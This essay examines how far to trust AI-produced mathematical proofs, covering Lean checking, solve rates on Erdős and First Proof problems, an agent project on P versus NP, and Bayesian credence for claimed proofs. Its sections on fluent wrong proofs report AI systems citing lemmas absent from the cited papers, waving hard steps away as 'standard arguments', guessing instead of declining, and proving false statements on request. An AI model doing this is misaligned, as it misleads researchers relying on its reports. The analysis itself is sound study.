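Aaronson thinks a Lean proof settles the question of correctness. In his post on VP ≠ VNP, he wrote that Lean certifies proofs to a considerably higher standard than mathematicians normally demand of a journal paper. He has lost patience with people who declare a theorem unproved because of unused Lean code or small differences between the code and the paper, but he still wants to hear from experts about real technical problems. He also cares about understanding, which he hopes to keep "at the center of our enterprise".

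Gasarch is more cautious about the formal statement. He expects people to read and repair the proofs and to produce enlightening versions, but thinks all of this will take time. He and Aaronson disagree less than it may seem. Specialists can settle whether the formal statement of one theorem is right by reading its definitions, as Szeider did for 3-SAT. Understanding the argument takes much longer, but we can believe the theorem before we understand its proof.

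Some groups do this reading before anything becomes public. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that their committee of five physicists and mathematicians was checking that the Lean definitions and statements matched the standard ones, and comparing the formal proof with the informal treatment. They planned to release the Lean code only afterwards. Checking first protects the public from an embarrassing mistake, but outsiders cannot run the check themselves until the code is released.

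Others want the usual peer review even when Lean has verified the proof. The Clay Institute's rules require it for the prizes. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted, which includes Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, doesn't insist on journals, but it said that only the mathematical community can assess the October results as they need to be assessed. It called the release the beginning of the process of human understanding, not its completion.

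There is a good case for refereeing a paper whose theorem Lean has already checked. A referee can notice that a lemma in the text is false, that the central idea appeared in someone else's work, or that the introduction claims more than the theorem proves. These errors matter because mathematicians will rely on the paper's lemmas, attributions and introduction. The case is much weaker if the purpose is to confirm that the theorem is true. Referees approved "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search", which was wrong, and couldn't certify Hales's correct proof. If several kernels have accepted a correctly stated theorem, it would be odd to wait for two referees to read the paper before believing it. Referees' time is better spent checking the exposition.

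## How often AI systems are right on open problems

An AI system's record on open problems depends heavily on what we count. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 problems and offers proofs for 200, of which 80 are correct. Suppose also that 50 of the 200 come with a formal proof that the proof checker Lean accepts, and that all 50 are correct. The system's *solve rate*, the share of attempted problems it solved, is 8%. Its *proof accuracy*, the share of offered proofs that are correct, is 40%. Its *checked accuracy*, the share of checker-accepted proofs that are correct, is 100%.

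The solve rate helps someone decide whether an attempt is worth the money, but judging an existing proof requires one of the other two measures. A low solve rate doesn't count against a particular proof, because a system that solves one problem in a hundred and returns nothing for the other 99 has a proof accuracy of 100%.

### Problems solved out of problems attempted

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, including the Unique Games theorem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its internal model about 4,000 major problems, so it published manuscripts on about 9% of them. By OpenAI's own count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. The full solutions, about 234, cover just under 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems.

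This rate applies to a particular model given a particular amount of thinking time. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro per result, and longer runs might have solved more problems.

Two other tests accepted only Lean proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports how a system that combines language models with Lean performed on open Erdős problems and on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the research group Epoch AI describes its test of five models on 68 Erdős problems.

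| Test | Attempted | Solved | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October release, all results | About 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| The same release, full solutions only | About 4,000 | About 234 | 6% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, OEIS conjectures | 492 | 44 | 9% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| Epoch AI, each of four other models | 68 | 0 | 0% |

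The rows aren't directly comparable because the problems differ so much. Many Erdős problems never attracted much attention and turned out to be easy. Epoch AI therefore asked Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues them, to pick the unsolved ones he considered significant and difficult. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

Requiring a Lean proof also lowers the solve rate. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model could find such an argument and still reach its spending limit before formalising it.

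Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets. GPT-6 Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but it solved two others in only one of three attempts each. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a problem is beyond a model. However, all 172 attempts on the problems that remained unsolved failed. In total, Astra solved five of the 68 problems. Each successful attempt cost less than $1,400, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, so nearly all the money was spent on failed attempts.

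Bloom told Physics World that AI seems much better at some kinds of mathematics than others (*AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics*, 2026). As far as he knew in May, it had done nothing interesting in category theory, an especially abstract field. We also can't apply the 9% from OpenAI's list to P versus NP, which is much harder than a typical problem on such a list. The day after the release, Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that it might contain more progress in theoretical computer science than the previous three decades, but that none of the results brought P versus NP any closer to a solution.

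### Solutions that were already in the literature

A solve rate can also be too high because some of the "open" problems already have solutions. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), Bloom pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions that were already published, and Weil deleted the post. *AI and Math State of the Art* reports that the model found ten existing papers and no new proofs.

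Even if all the proofs in those papers were correct, the model's solve rate on problems that were really open would still be zero. Finding the papers was useful, since even the person who keeps the catalogue hadn't known about them, but a literature search doesn't show whether a system can prove something new.

Terence Tao's wiki page on AI contributions to the Erdős problems begins with several cautions. The problems vary enormously in difficulty, so a count of solutions means little by itself. A problem listed as open may turn out to have been solved earlier. People report successes much more often than failures, so the page can't be used to calculate a solve rate. Tao also warns that a formal proof may exploit a mistake in the formal statement.

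Within months, AI systems had produced real solutions. Physics World reports that Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro the statement of an Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years. The model found a proof of less than a page, using an unexpected approach. Bloom himself put his name to a paper verifying the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. After these results, the October 2025 mistake is no longer a reason to doubt that AI can find new proofs, though it still shows the need to search the literature before announcing a solution. The same mistake is unlikely with P versus NP, because many people would notice if someone had already settled it.

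### Correct proofs out of proofs offered

Measuring proof accuracy requires grading every proof a system offers, including those its makers would rather not publish. Google DeepMind did this for a system based on its Gemini model. Tony Feng and colleagues report the results in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). They ran the system on 700 problems that Bloom's catalogue listed as open. An AI verifier then removed answers it judged wrong, leaving 212 candidates.

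Human experts could clearly grade 200 of the answers. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63, or 31.5%, technically correct. But 50 of the 63 solved a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. Only 13 answers, or 6.5%, solved the intended problem, and eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature.

These figures describe a system from late 2025. More recent evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI on problems whose solutions they have found but not published. The organisers can use these solutions to recognise wrong answers, and a system can't look up the proofs.

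The first round, in February 2026, was informal. OpenAI let an internal model attempt all ten problems with limited human supervision, and for some of them its staff chose the best of several attempts. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company estimates that at least five of the proofs were probably correct. Its specialists had initially believed a sixth, but after seeing the organisers' comments and other people's analysis, the company concluded that this proof was wrong.

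The second round was much stricter, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof Second Batch*. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, for up to 24 hours each and without human help. They replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three specialist referees. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor only if it was so easy to fix that the referee wouldn't need to see the correction.

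The systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems, and seven problems received at least one passing solution. All four systems submitted a solution to Problem 4, which concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes, but none made substantial progress.

In the third round, held in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, two more than OpenAI's model had solved in the previous round (First Proof, 2026). ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that makes many calls to models from several companies, did best, solving nine. It cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra alone. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, submitted only solutions with major errors.

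Astra submitted solutions to all ten problems, so its proof accuracy was also 70%. With only ten problems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 35% to 93%. The interval for ProofCouncil's nine out of ten runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The problems were also easier than famous open ones in one important respect, because each had a known proof of at most 12 pages.

#### Why accuracy falls on harder problems

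We can calculate how proof accuracy depends on the difficulty of the problems. Let s be the solve rate, and let f be the share of failed attempts after which the system offers a false proof instead of nothing. Out of all attempts, a share s produces correct proofs and a share f(1 − s) produces false ones, so the proof accuracy is

s / (s + f(1 − s)).

| Solve rate s | Accuracy if every failure produces a false proof (f = 1) | Accuracy if one failure in ten does (f = 0.1) |
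|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 96% |
| 6% | 6% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |

A system that always answers is right only as often as it solves the problem. If a system solves certain problems once in a thousand attempts and declines to answer after nine in ten of its failures, nearly all the answers it does give to those problems are still wrong. High accuracy on First Proof's problems therefore doesn't carry over to P versus NP unless the system also recognises almost all its failures.

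#### Errors in the October release

Nobody has graded all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts, but readers found some errors quickly. The company withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It had repaired 14 others by 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. Four days was too short for anyone to read most of the papers closely, so 2.4% is best treated as a minimum for the share that contained mistakes. Most of the mistakes found were repairable.

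The sign error behind the three withdrawals invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Other papers in the release also depend on one another. One shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof uses two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be about 86%.

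The lack of a Lean proof on the day of release was not a sign that a result was wrong. In his first list of the main complexity results, Fortnow marked the Unique Games theorem and a faster matrix multiplication method as formalised, but not the theorem that L = RL = BPL. OpenAI later released a Lean proof of that theorem. One of the most surprising October results, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, also has independent support, because it follows at once from the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved in November.

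### How a fluent wrong proof comes about

The referees in the second First Proof round often noticed that the AI solutions worked through routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes with a remark that a claim follows from "standard arguments". Other solutions cited papers that didn't contain the results attributed to them.

Problem 3 is a good example because it has an easy half and a hard half. Some non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is independently kept with probability p. For which p do the kept weights total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are?

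With three weights of 1/3 and p = 0.4, one weight isn't enough, so we need to keep at least two. The probability of that is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

which is less than 0.4, so the inequality fails for p = 0.4. Similar counterexamples rule out most values of p above 1/3. The hard half is to prove that the inequality holds for smaller p. Even the human authors managed this only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, using a partial result on a conjecture that is almost 40 years old.

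One system, built at the University of California, Los Angeles, got the easy half of its problem right. For the hard half, it relied on two lemmas that it attributed to published papers. The referees couldn't find either lemma in those papers, and they constructed a counterexample to one of the lemmas. All three referees rejected the solution. A reader who checked only the paper's counterexamples and general style would have found nothing wrong.

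#### Rewards for answering

Training and testing can encourage confident guesses. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by leaving a blank, so it scores higher if it always guesses. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and it helps only when the model's chance of being right is above one half. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests don't penalize wrong answers more than blanks and therefore reward confident guesses.

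Proofs are also much harder to check than final answers, which a program can easily compare with the right number. A model trained mostly on final answers can therefore be rewarded for a correct answer that it reached through an invalid argument.

Instructions can have a similar effect. In the second First Proof round, OpenAI prompted ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to work very hard and "not return until a complete proof is achieved". A model that follows this instruction literally can't report that it failed.

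In its third round, First Proof gave wrong answers negative scores so that systems would have a reason to submit nothing. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows that Siege, a system from Anthropic, left some problems unanswered. GPT-6 Astra still submitted three wrong solutions out of ten. The penalty encourages developers to build systems that decline to answer, but it can't make an existing model better at recognising its own mistakes.

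#### Proving false statements on request

Models also tend to accept the premise of a question. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev altered competition problems to make the statements false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, accepted the false statement in 29% of cases.

A system can also choose a false statement itself and then try to prove it. Problem 1 in the second First Proof round asked whether a certain kind of mathematical structure exists. It does, but a system from Princeton University tried to prove that it doesn't. The system added an unnecessary hypothesis and spent most of the solution verifying it.

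This matters for P versus NP because people usually ask for a proof of the answer they prefer. A simple precaution is to ask the same system, in a fresh session, to prove the opposite. If it first offers a proof of P ≠ NP and then an equally confident proof of P = NP, at least one is wrong, and its confidence does not indicate which. If it declines the second request, that is mildly reassuring, but it may decline only because most of the literature favors P ≠ NP.

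#### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Having another AI system check proofs can save human experts a lot of work, but many flawed proofs can still get through. In Google DeepMind's run over the Erdős problems, an AI verifier narrowed 700 answers to 212, and about two thirds of those 212 were fundamentally flawed.

An AI reviewer built on the same model as the author may miss the author's mistakes. In the second First Proof round, the UCLA system and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used the same underlying model. They gave similar solutions to Problem 1, and both failed to cite the same earlier work by Dan Turetsky. The referees rejected both solutions to Problem 3. The UCLA system's attempt at that problem cost $637 and ChatGPT's cost $16, so the extra computing didn't help there.

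ProofCouncil did solve Problem 3 with the same main model, but it also used models from Google and Anthropic. Its success on this and other problems suggests that different reviewers help, but other differences between the systems, including the amount of computing, could also explain it.

### Correct proofs out of those a checker accepted

Checked accuracy is much higher than proof accuracy because Lean rejects any proof that contains a false step, however fluently it is written. In Epoch AI's main test, every failed attempt ended when the model reached its spending limit without a verified proof, so nobody had to read dozens of false proofs to find the two correct ones.

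In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented ten results on old open problems. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with complete Lean proofs that contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. OpenAI selected the ten results, so they don't give a solve rate, but they do count towards checked accuracy.

The October release is a larger sample. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, or about 156 if we count by problem. Nobody has reported that any of these is false, so the 3/N rule from the record of human claims gives an upper limit of about 2% on the failure rate, assuming somebody would have noticed a failure. Leech and colleagues also reported that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

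Failures are most likely to occur in the formal statement. Epoch AI had AI systems write 18 of its 68 formal statements and warned that some might contain errors. A model could then solve the formal problem without solving the original one, much as Google DeepMind's system gave 50 correct answers to questions that differed from the ones Erdős had posed.

### What AI systems have done on P versus NP

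The first well-known attempt was a 97-turn dialogue that Xu, Zhou and their co-authors held with GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 was weak at mathematics by current standards, and the dialogue is now mainly of historical interest.

By 2026, people had begun using Lean in attempts to settle P versus NP. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, Fortnow told readers not to waste their time on a formal approach, and singled out Dmitry Khanukov. According to one of Fortnow's readers, Khanukov had announced that only a couple of lemmas remained to be proved. The reader thought this sounded uninformed, but admitted that he or she didn't read Lean fluently and complained that Khanukov never explained his strategy. Fortnow expects any proof of P ≠ NP to come from the right intuitive idea, not from formal manipulation.

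His advice is sound for someone who hopes Lean will supply the idea. It is less convincing as a general warning, because four months later AI systems were producing both new ideas in complexity theory and the Lean proofs to support them. A couple of missing lemmas can contain the entire difficulty of a problem. For example, we can write a valid Lean proof of P ≠ NP today if we leave one lemma unproved, namely that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm.

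#### The public agent project

The largest public attempt began on 22 November 2026 on the website pequalnp.com. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes it as a project of Brilliant, which makes a design tool. After about twenty hours, the site listed 117 agents, 5,369 agent sessions, 457 checked lemmas and five refuted claims.

Thirty of the agents direct the other 87 in six research programmes. One formalises known results, and another looks for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem. The others study geometric complexity theory, lower bounds for circuits, the lengths of proofs, and *meta-complexity*, which is the study of how hard it is to determine the complexity of a problem. Some agents argue on paper, and others then write the surviving steps in Lean. A separate group looks only for counterexamples, and the site gives refutations the same standing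 as proofs. Another group tests each approach against the three known barriers.

A lemma counts as checked only if it meets several conditions:

- It compiles in a fixed version of Lean and Mathlib.
- The kernel accepts it a second time.
- It proves exactly the statement on record.
- It uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

The project also bans "native_decide", a command that trusts the result of a compiled program instead of having the kernel check every step. Outsiders can attempt an open step under the same rules, and 38 outsiders had proved 48 steps by the morning of 23 November.

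These are good rules, and they make it very likely that the lemmas are true as formally stated. But another agent judges whether each formal statement matches its description in words, and agents also decide which barrier an approach would hit. Lean can't check these judgments, and they are the weakest part of the project. Maier found no human complexity theorists named as reviewers on the site. He also recalls a study of 936 AI "scientists" in which agents built on the same models shared blind spots when they reviewed text.

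None of the six programmes had reached a checked milestone. One typical lemma showed that in a smallest circuit, a certain kind of internal wire can feed at most two gates. According to the site, this doesn't give the gate counts needed for its main approach. The search for a fast algorithm had produced three refuted claims and no checked lemma.

The question was still open a week later. GeekRadar's *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (29 November 2026) attributes the project to Open Goat and reports no breakthrough. According to the site's page *An agent in the attack*, the site has since taken on a second cause, a search for existing drugs that may treat rare diseases.

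#### Why lemmas don't measure distance

The count of 457 lemmas doesn't measure how close the agents are to a proof, partly because it depends on how they divide up the work. An agent can prove "A and B" as one lemma or prove A and B separately, and the second choice doubles the count without adding any mathematics. The count also includes 117 lemmas from the library of known results.

The percentage of planned lemmas checked is a poor measure of progress toward a proof. The meta-complexity programme had checked 116 of 513, or 23%, but the agents wrote the plan themselves. If one of the remaining lemmas is false, the plan fails, even if the agents prove the other 512. After Razborov's 1985 theorem on Clique, for example, a proof of P ≠ NP seemed to lack only one step, but that step turned out to be false.

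GeekRadar points out that a single lemma could be worth more than thousands of routine ones if it removes an assumption that every earlier proof needed. The number of lemmas can therefore rise without any progress, and a real breakthrough might raise it by only one.

The site displays 224 checked lemmas for P ≠ NP and none for P = NP, with a note that this is not a probability. Still, its live counter and "race" view encourage people to read it as one. The difference is mostly due to which answer the agents are trying to prove.

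A better measure is whether the agents prove something that complexity theorists have long wanted. For general circuits, the best lower bounds for explicit functions are only a little above three gates per input, so a bound of four would be a notable advance. One of Fortnow's readers suggested another target, a superpolynomial lower bound for *threshold circuits* of constant depth, whose gates can count how many of their inputs are 1. Researchers have tried for almost 40 years to prove such a bound for any problem in NP, without success. Such a proof would not settle P versus NP, but it would be much stronger evidence of progress than a large number of additional lemmas.

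## How far a new claim should move belief

A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. When an AI system announces a proof of P ≠ NP, we need one credence for the theorem and another for the validity of the proof. Someone may be 96% sure that P ≠ NP and still give a new proof less than a 1% chance of being valid. The credence for the proof should not exceed the credence for the theorem, because if the proof is valid, the theorem is true.

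### How sure researchers are that P ≠ NP

*SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* gives the results of Gasarch's three polls on whether P = NP. The last column shows the share for P ≠ NP among respondents who chose either P = NP or P ≠ NP.

| Poll | Replies | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Share for P ≠ NP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% |

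Support for P ≠ NP rose from 61% of all replies to 83% and then 88%, but it hardly changed among people who chose a side. The number of people who said they didn't know fell from 22 in 2002 to zero in 2019, and Gasarch suspects that this was partly because he had switched to an online form.

He also reports that 99% of the experts, meaning people known to have thought seriously about the problem, chose P ≠ NP in 2019, compared with 87% of the others. These figures fit the totals only if there were about ten experts, so 99% can't be an exact count. The share of votes also doesn't measure how confident respondents were, since the vote would be unanimous even if each of them were only 60% sure that P ≠ NP.

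Expert majorities are often right about open problems, and *Guess Which Way?* (2024) gives the four-colour theorem as an example. But expert majorities did badly in the autumn of 2026. In his blog post with Fortnow on the fallen conjectures, Gasarch reports being right about only one of his four favourite hardness assumptions. The Unique Games Conjecture was true, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and the conjectures about 3SUM and shortest paths in networks were false. Many theorists were also extremely confident that multiplying two n × n matrices takes only slightly more than n² steps. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI then proved the true exponent is 9/4 for algorithms that use only arithmetic. P ≠ NP has better support than the conjectures that fell, because of the Cook–Levin theorem, but a near-unanimous vote now seems less impressive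 than it did in 2019.

#### Aaronson's three figures

Aaronson lowered his credence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH and raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. He didn't explain the size of either change.

A 97% belief that P ≠ NP can be treated as 100 equally likely possibilities, with P ≠ NP in 97 and P = NP in three. ETH implies P ≠ NP, so it can hold only in some of the 97. Refuting ETH removes those possibilities and leaves the three in which P = NP. If ETH held in 40, then 57 of the remaining 60 have P ≠ NP, which is 95%. Aaronson's small change therefore makes sense for someone who was about 40% sure of ETH. Someone who was 80% sure of it should have dropped to 17 out of 20, or 85%, if they learned nothing else. The complexity theorist Paul Beame had already said in the 2019 poll that P ≠ NP could plausibly be true even if a stronger version of ETH was false.

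VP ≠ VNP works the other way because the circuit version of P ≠ NP implies it, with the caveat about number systems mentioned earlier. Start with 95 possibilities for P ≠ NP and five for P = NP. The new theorem removes almost none of the 95, but it removes any of the five in which VP = VNP. Removing one of them gives 95 out of 99, or 96%. The small rise suggests that Aaronson thought VP ≠ VNP was likely even if P = NP. (He gave whole percentages, so these reconstructions are rough.)

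### Bayes' rule for a claimed proof

For the second credence it is easier to use *odds*, the probability that the proof is valid divided by the probability that it is faulty. Bayes' rule then says

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the proof is valid) / (chance of the evidence if it is faulty).

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and leaves belief unchanged.

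We can start from odds of 1 to 117, which the rule of succession gives for the 116 entries on Woeginger's list. The other figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for proofs of P ≠ NP.

Suppose valid proofs get a favourable referee report 80% of the time and faulty ones 5% of the time. A favourable report then multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by 80/5 = 16, from 1:117 to 16:117, which is a probability of about 12%. The probability is still low because most approvals go to faulty proofs. If 100 of 11,800 claims are valid, referees approve 80 of the valid proofs and 585 of the 11,700 faulty ones.

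The next case is a claim that comes with a formal proof whose statement experts have audited. We assume that 0.01% of faulty claims reach this stage and that 50% of valid ones do, since attempts to formalise a valid proof may fail. A valid claim is then 5,000 times as likely as a faulty one to get this far, so the odds that the claim is valid become 5,000 to 117, a probability of about 98%. Of the 11,800 claims, 50 valid ones and about one faulty one get through.

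Credence in the theorem changes much less. If it starts at 96%, the referee report raises it to about 96.5% and the formal proof to 99.9%.

A proof of P = NP would be different, because the conclusion itself is improbable. If P = NP is 24 times less likely than P ≠ NP, and authors are equally good at proving whichever answer is true, we should start from odds of about 1 to 2,800. The same formal proof then raises the probability to only about 64%. But the assumption about authors is doubtful. In his 2019 poll, Gasarch asked people who believed P ≠ NP to imagine three trusted experts waking them at 3 a.m. to announce a solution, then leaving without saying which way it went. Of the 89 who answered, 17 would switch to P = NP, and Gasarch said he would too. They may think that someone could find a clever algorithm overnight, while a proof of P ≠ NP seems very far away. If that is right, a claimed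 proof of P = NP deserves better starting odds than 1 to 2,800.

#### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes the inputs for the formal proof.

| Change | Credence in the proof |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 90% of valid claims get through, not 50% | 99% |
| 10% of valid claims get through | 90% |
| Starting odds of 1 to 1,001 | 83% |
| 0.1% of faulty claims get through, not 0.01% | 81% |
| 1% of faulty claims get through | 30% |
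| 1% of faulty claims get through, and starting odds of 1 to 1,001 | 5% |

The share of valid claims that get through matters least, because raising it from 50% to 100% can only double the odds. Our estimates of the starting odds and of the share of faulty claims that get through could each be wrong by a factor of ten or more. We can do little about the starting odds, but more careful checking lets fewer faulty claims through. A file that compiles but whose statement no one has audited probably belongs in one of the last two rows.

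The 0.01% figure also has to account for every attempt the author made. Suppose a system writes 1,000 faulty versions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of getting through, and its owner publishes whichever one does. The chance that at least one gets through is about 10%, and the credence in the published proof falls to about 4%. Authors can also submit a paper to one journal after another. If ten referees in turn each have a 5% chance of approving a faulty paper, the chance of at least one approval is 40%. Even if a valid paper were certain to be approved by at least one referee, an approval obtained this way would raise the credence only to about 2%.

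### Two checks that share a fault

We can multiply the likelihood ratios of two independent checks, but if the checks can fail for the same reason, multiplying makes the evidence look far stronger than it is.

Suppose that one in 1,000 faulty claims has a formal statement so wrong that the file does prove it. Every kernel will accept such a file because it contains no invalid step. Suppose also that each kernel has a bug that lets through one in 1,000 of the other faulty claims, and that the bugs are independent. As before, half of all valid claims pass.

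| Checks | Faulty claims that pass | Credence in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One kernel | 0.2% | 68% |
| Two kernels, if we wrongly multiply 0.2% by 0.2% | 0.0004% | 99.9% |
| Two kernels, calculated correctly | 0.1% | 81% |
| Three kernels | 0.1% | 81% |
| Two kernels and an audit that catches 99% of wrong statements | 0.0011% | 99.7% |

The second kernel's value depends on how often it accepts faulty claims that the first has already accepted. Here it accepts about half of them, because half have a wrong statement, which the kernels can't detect. A third kernel adds almost nothing. The audit helps so much because it checks for that fault. The same calculation applies to AI reviewers that miss the same errors.

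### Which earlier claims to compare it with

We get odds of 1 to 117 by treating a new claim as one more entry on Woeginger's list. If OpenAI or Anthropic announced a proof of P ≠ NP, we could instead compare it with the company's earlier results and start from much better odds. This is an example of the *reference-class problem*. An event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which one to use.

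The case for using the failed solutions is that the difficulty of the problem matters more than who is trying to solve it. Norbert Blum had an excellent record in circuit complexity, but his proof was still wrong. OpenAI's successes are also a selected sample, since its model solved less than a tenth of the problems it tried. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, noted that P ≠ NP was missing from the October release, "surely not for lack of trying". Two easier statements were also missing: that random choices never make the difference between polynomial and superpolynomial time (P = BPP), and that some problem in NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP, has no polynomial-size circuits. OpenAI can't yet prove these, so it has given us little reason to expect a correct proof of P ≠ NP.

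However, a problem's record of failures is mostly evidence about the people who have tried it so far. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that quantum computers can't give enormous speedups on most inputs for a certain kind of yes-or-no problem. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that a proof claimed in 2019 turned out to be fallacious, but that an AI system proved the conjecture in 2026. The earlier failure was no useful guide to whether the later proof was correct. The Riemann hypothesis had a much longer record of failures, with the same result. Aaronson now assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise.

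A third answer is to use neither class, because no past claim belongs to both, and instead try several starting odds to see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose, again for illustration, that 5% of a company's releases are wrong, which gives odds of 19 to 1 in favor of a release being correct.

| Starting odds | After a favourable referee report | After a formal proof with an audited statement |
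|---|---|---|
| 1 to 117, from failed solutions | 12% | 98% |
| 1 to 1, a compromise | 94% | 99.98% |
| 19 to 1, from the company's releases | 99.7% | 99.999% |

The choice of class almost entirely determines how far a paper without a formal proof should move belief, but it hardly matters once there is an audited formal proof. The third answer therefore seems best, and it gives us a reason to wait for the formal proof instead of arguing about the company's reputation.

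The last cell also counts some evidence twice. These companies' records are good partly because many of their results had already passed Lean. If we use that record to set the starting odds, we can't treat another Lean check as entirely new evidence.

A claim without a proof is much harder to judge. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported in late November on rumours of breakthroughs too dangerous to publish, and connected them with P versus NP. Such rumours might spread almost as easily if a company had found something much smaller, so their likelihood ratio for a secret solution is close to 1. Aaronson was virtually certain that the laboratories had important unpublished results in cryptography, but far less sure what they were, since the details might have changed as people passed them on. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced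 that they had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. This supports the general rumour, but it is very weak evidence for P = NP, because breaking one encryption scheme does not require a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

### Why Fortnow and Aaronson expect different things

The starting odds also depend on whether current AI systems could find a proof. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity on 3 December that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". He gave no date or probability, and had said the day before that nobody knows whether it will come in a week or a year.

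They both believe that P ≠ NP and treat the recent AI results as real, but they draw different conclusions from the lower bounds of late November. One bound shows that matrix multiplication needs more than about n² steps, which Aaronson had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. OpenAI released another the same evening, for the *Fourier transform*, which splits a signal into waves. It shows that circuits of a standard kind need about N√(log N) gates for N data points, and OpenAI also found circuits of about that size. If AI can prove one statement that seemed nearly as hard as P ≠ NP, Aaronson can reasonably expect it to prove others.

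Fortnow thinks these results don't address the main difficulty. The matrix and Fourier bounds, like VP ≠ VNP, concern only arithmetic circuits. After the proof of VP ≠ VNP, he wrote in Computational Complexity that P versus NP was still "far out of reach". He compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

#### Whether more research is enough

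Fortnow's answer to the 2019 poll suggests a simple model of the disagreement. He said the date when someone would settle P versus NP followed a Poisson distribution, so he would always say 50 years from now. In this model, the chance of a proof is the same every year, however long people have waited. With an average wait of 50 years, the chance of no proof in the next 30 is e^(−30/50), or about 55%.

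One of Fortnow's readers objected in December that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months. If AI does only ten years' worth per calendar year, and the chance of a proof depends on the amount of research, then 30 calendar years count as 300 and the chance of no proof falls to e^(−6), or about 0.25%. To keep his forecast, Fortnow has to deny that more research of the present kind will eventually produce a proof. He did so in November, when he wrote in Computational Complexity that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

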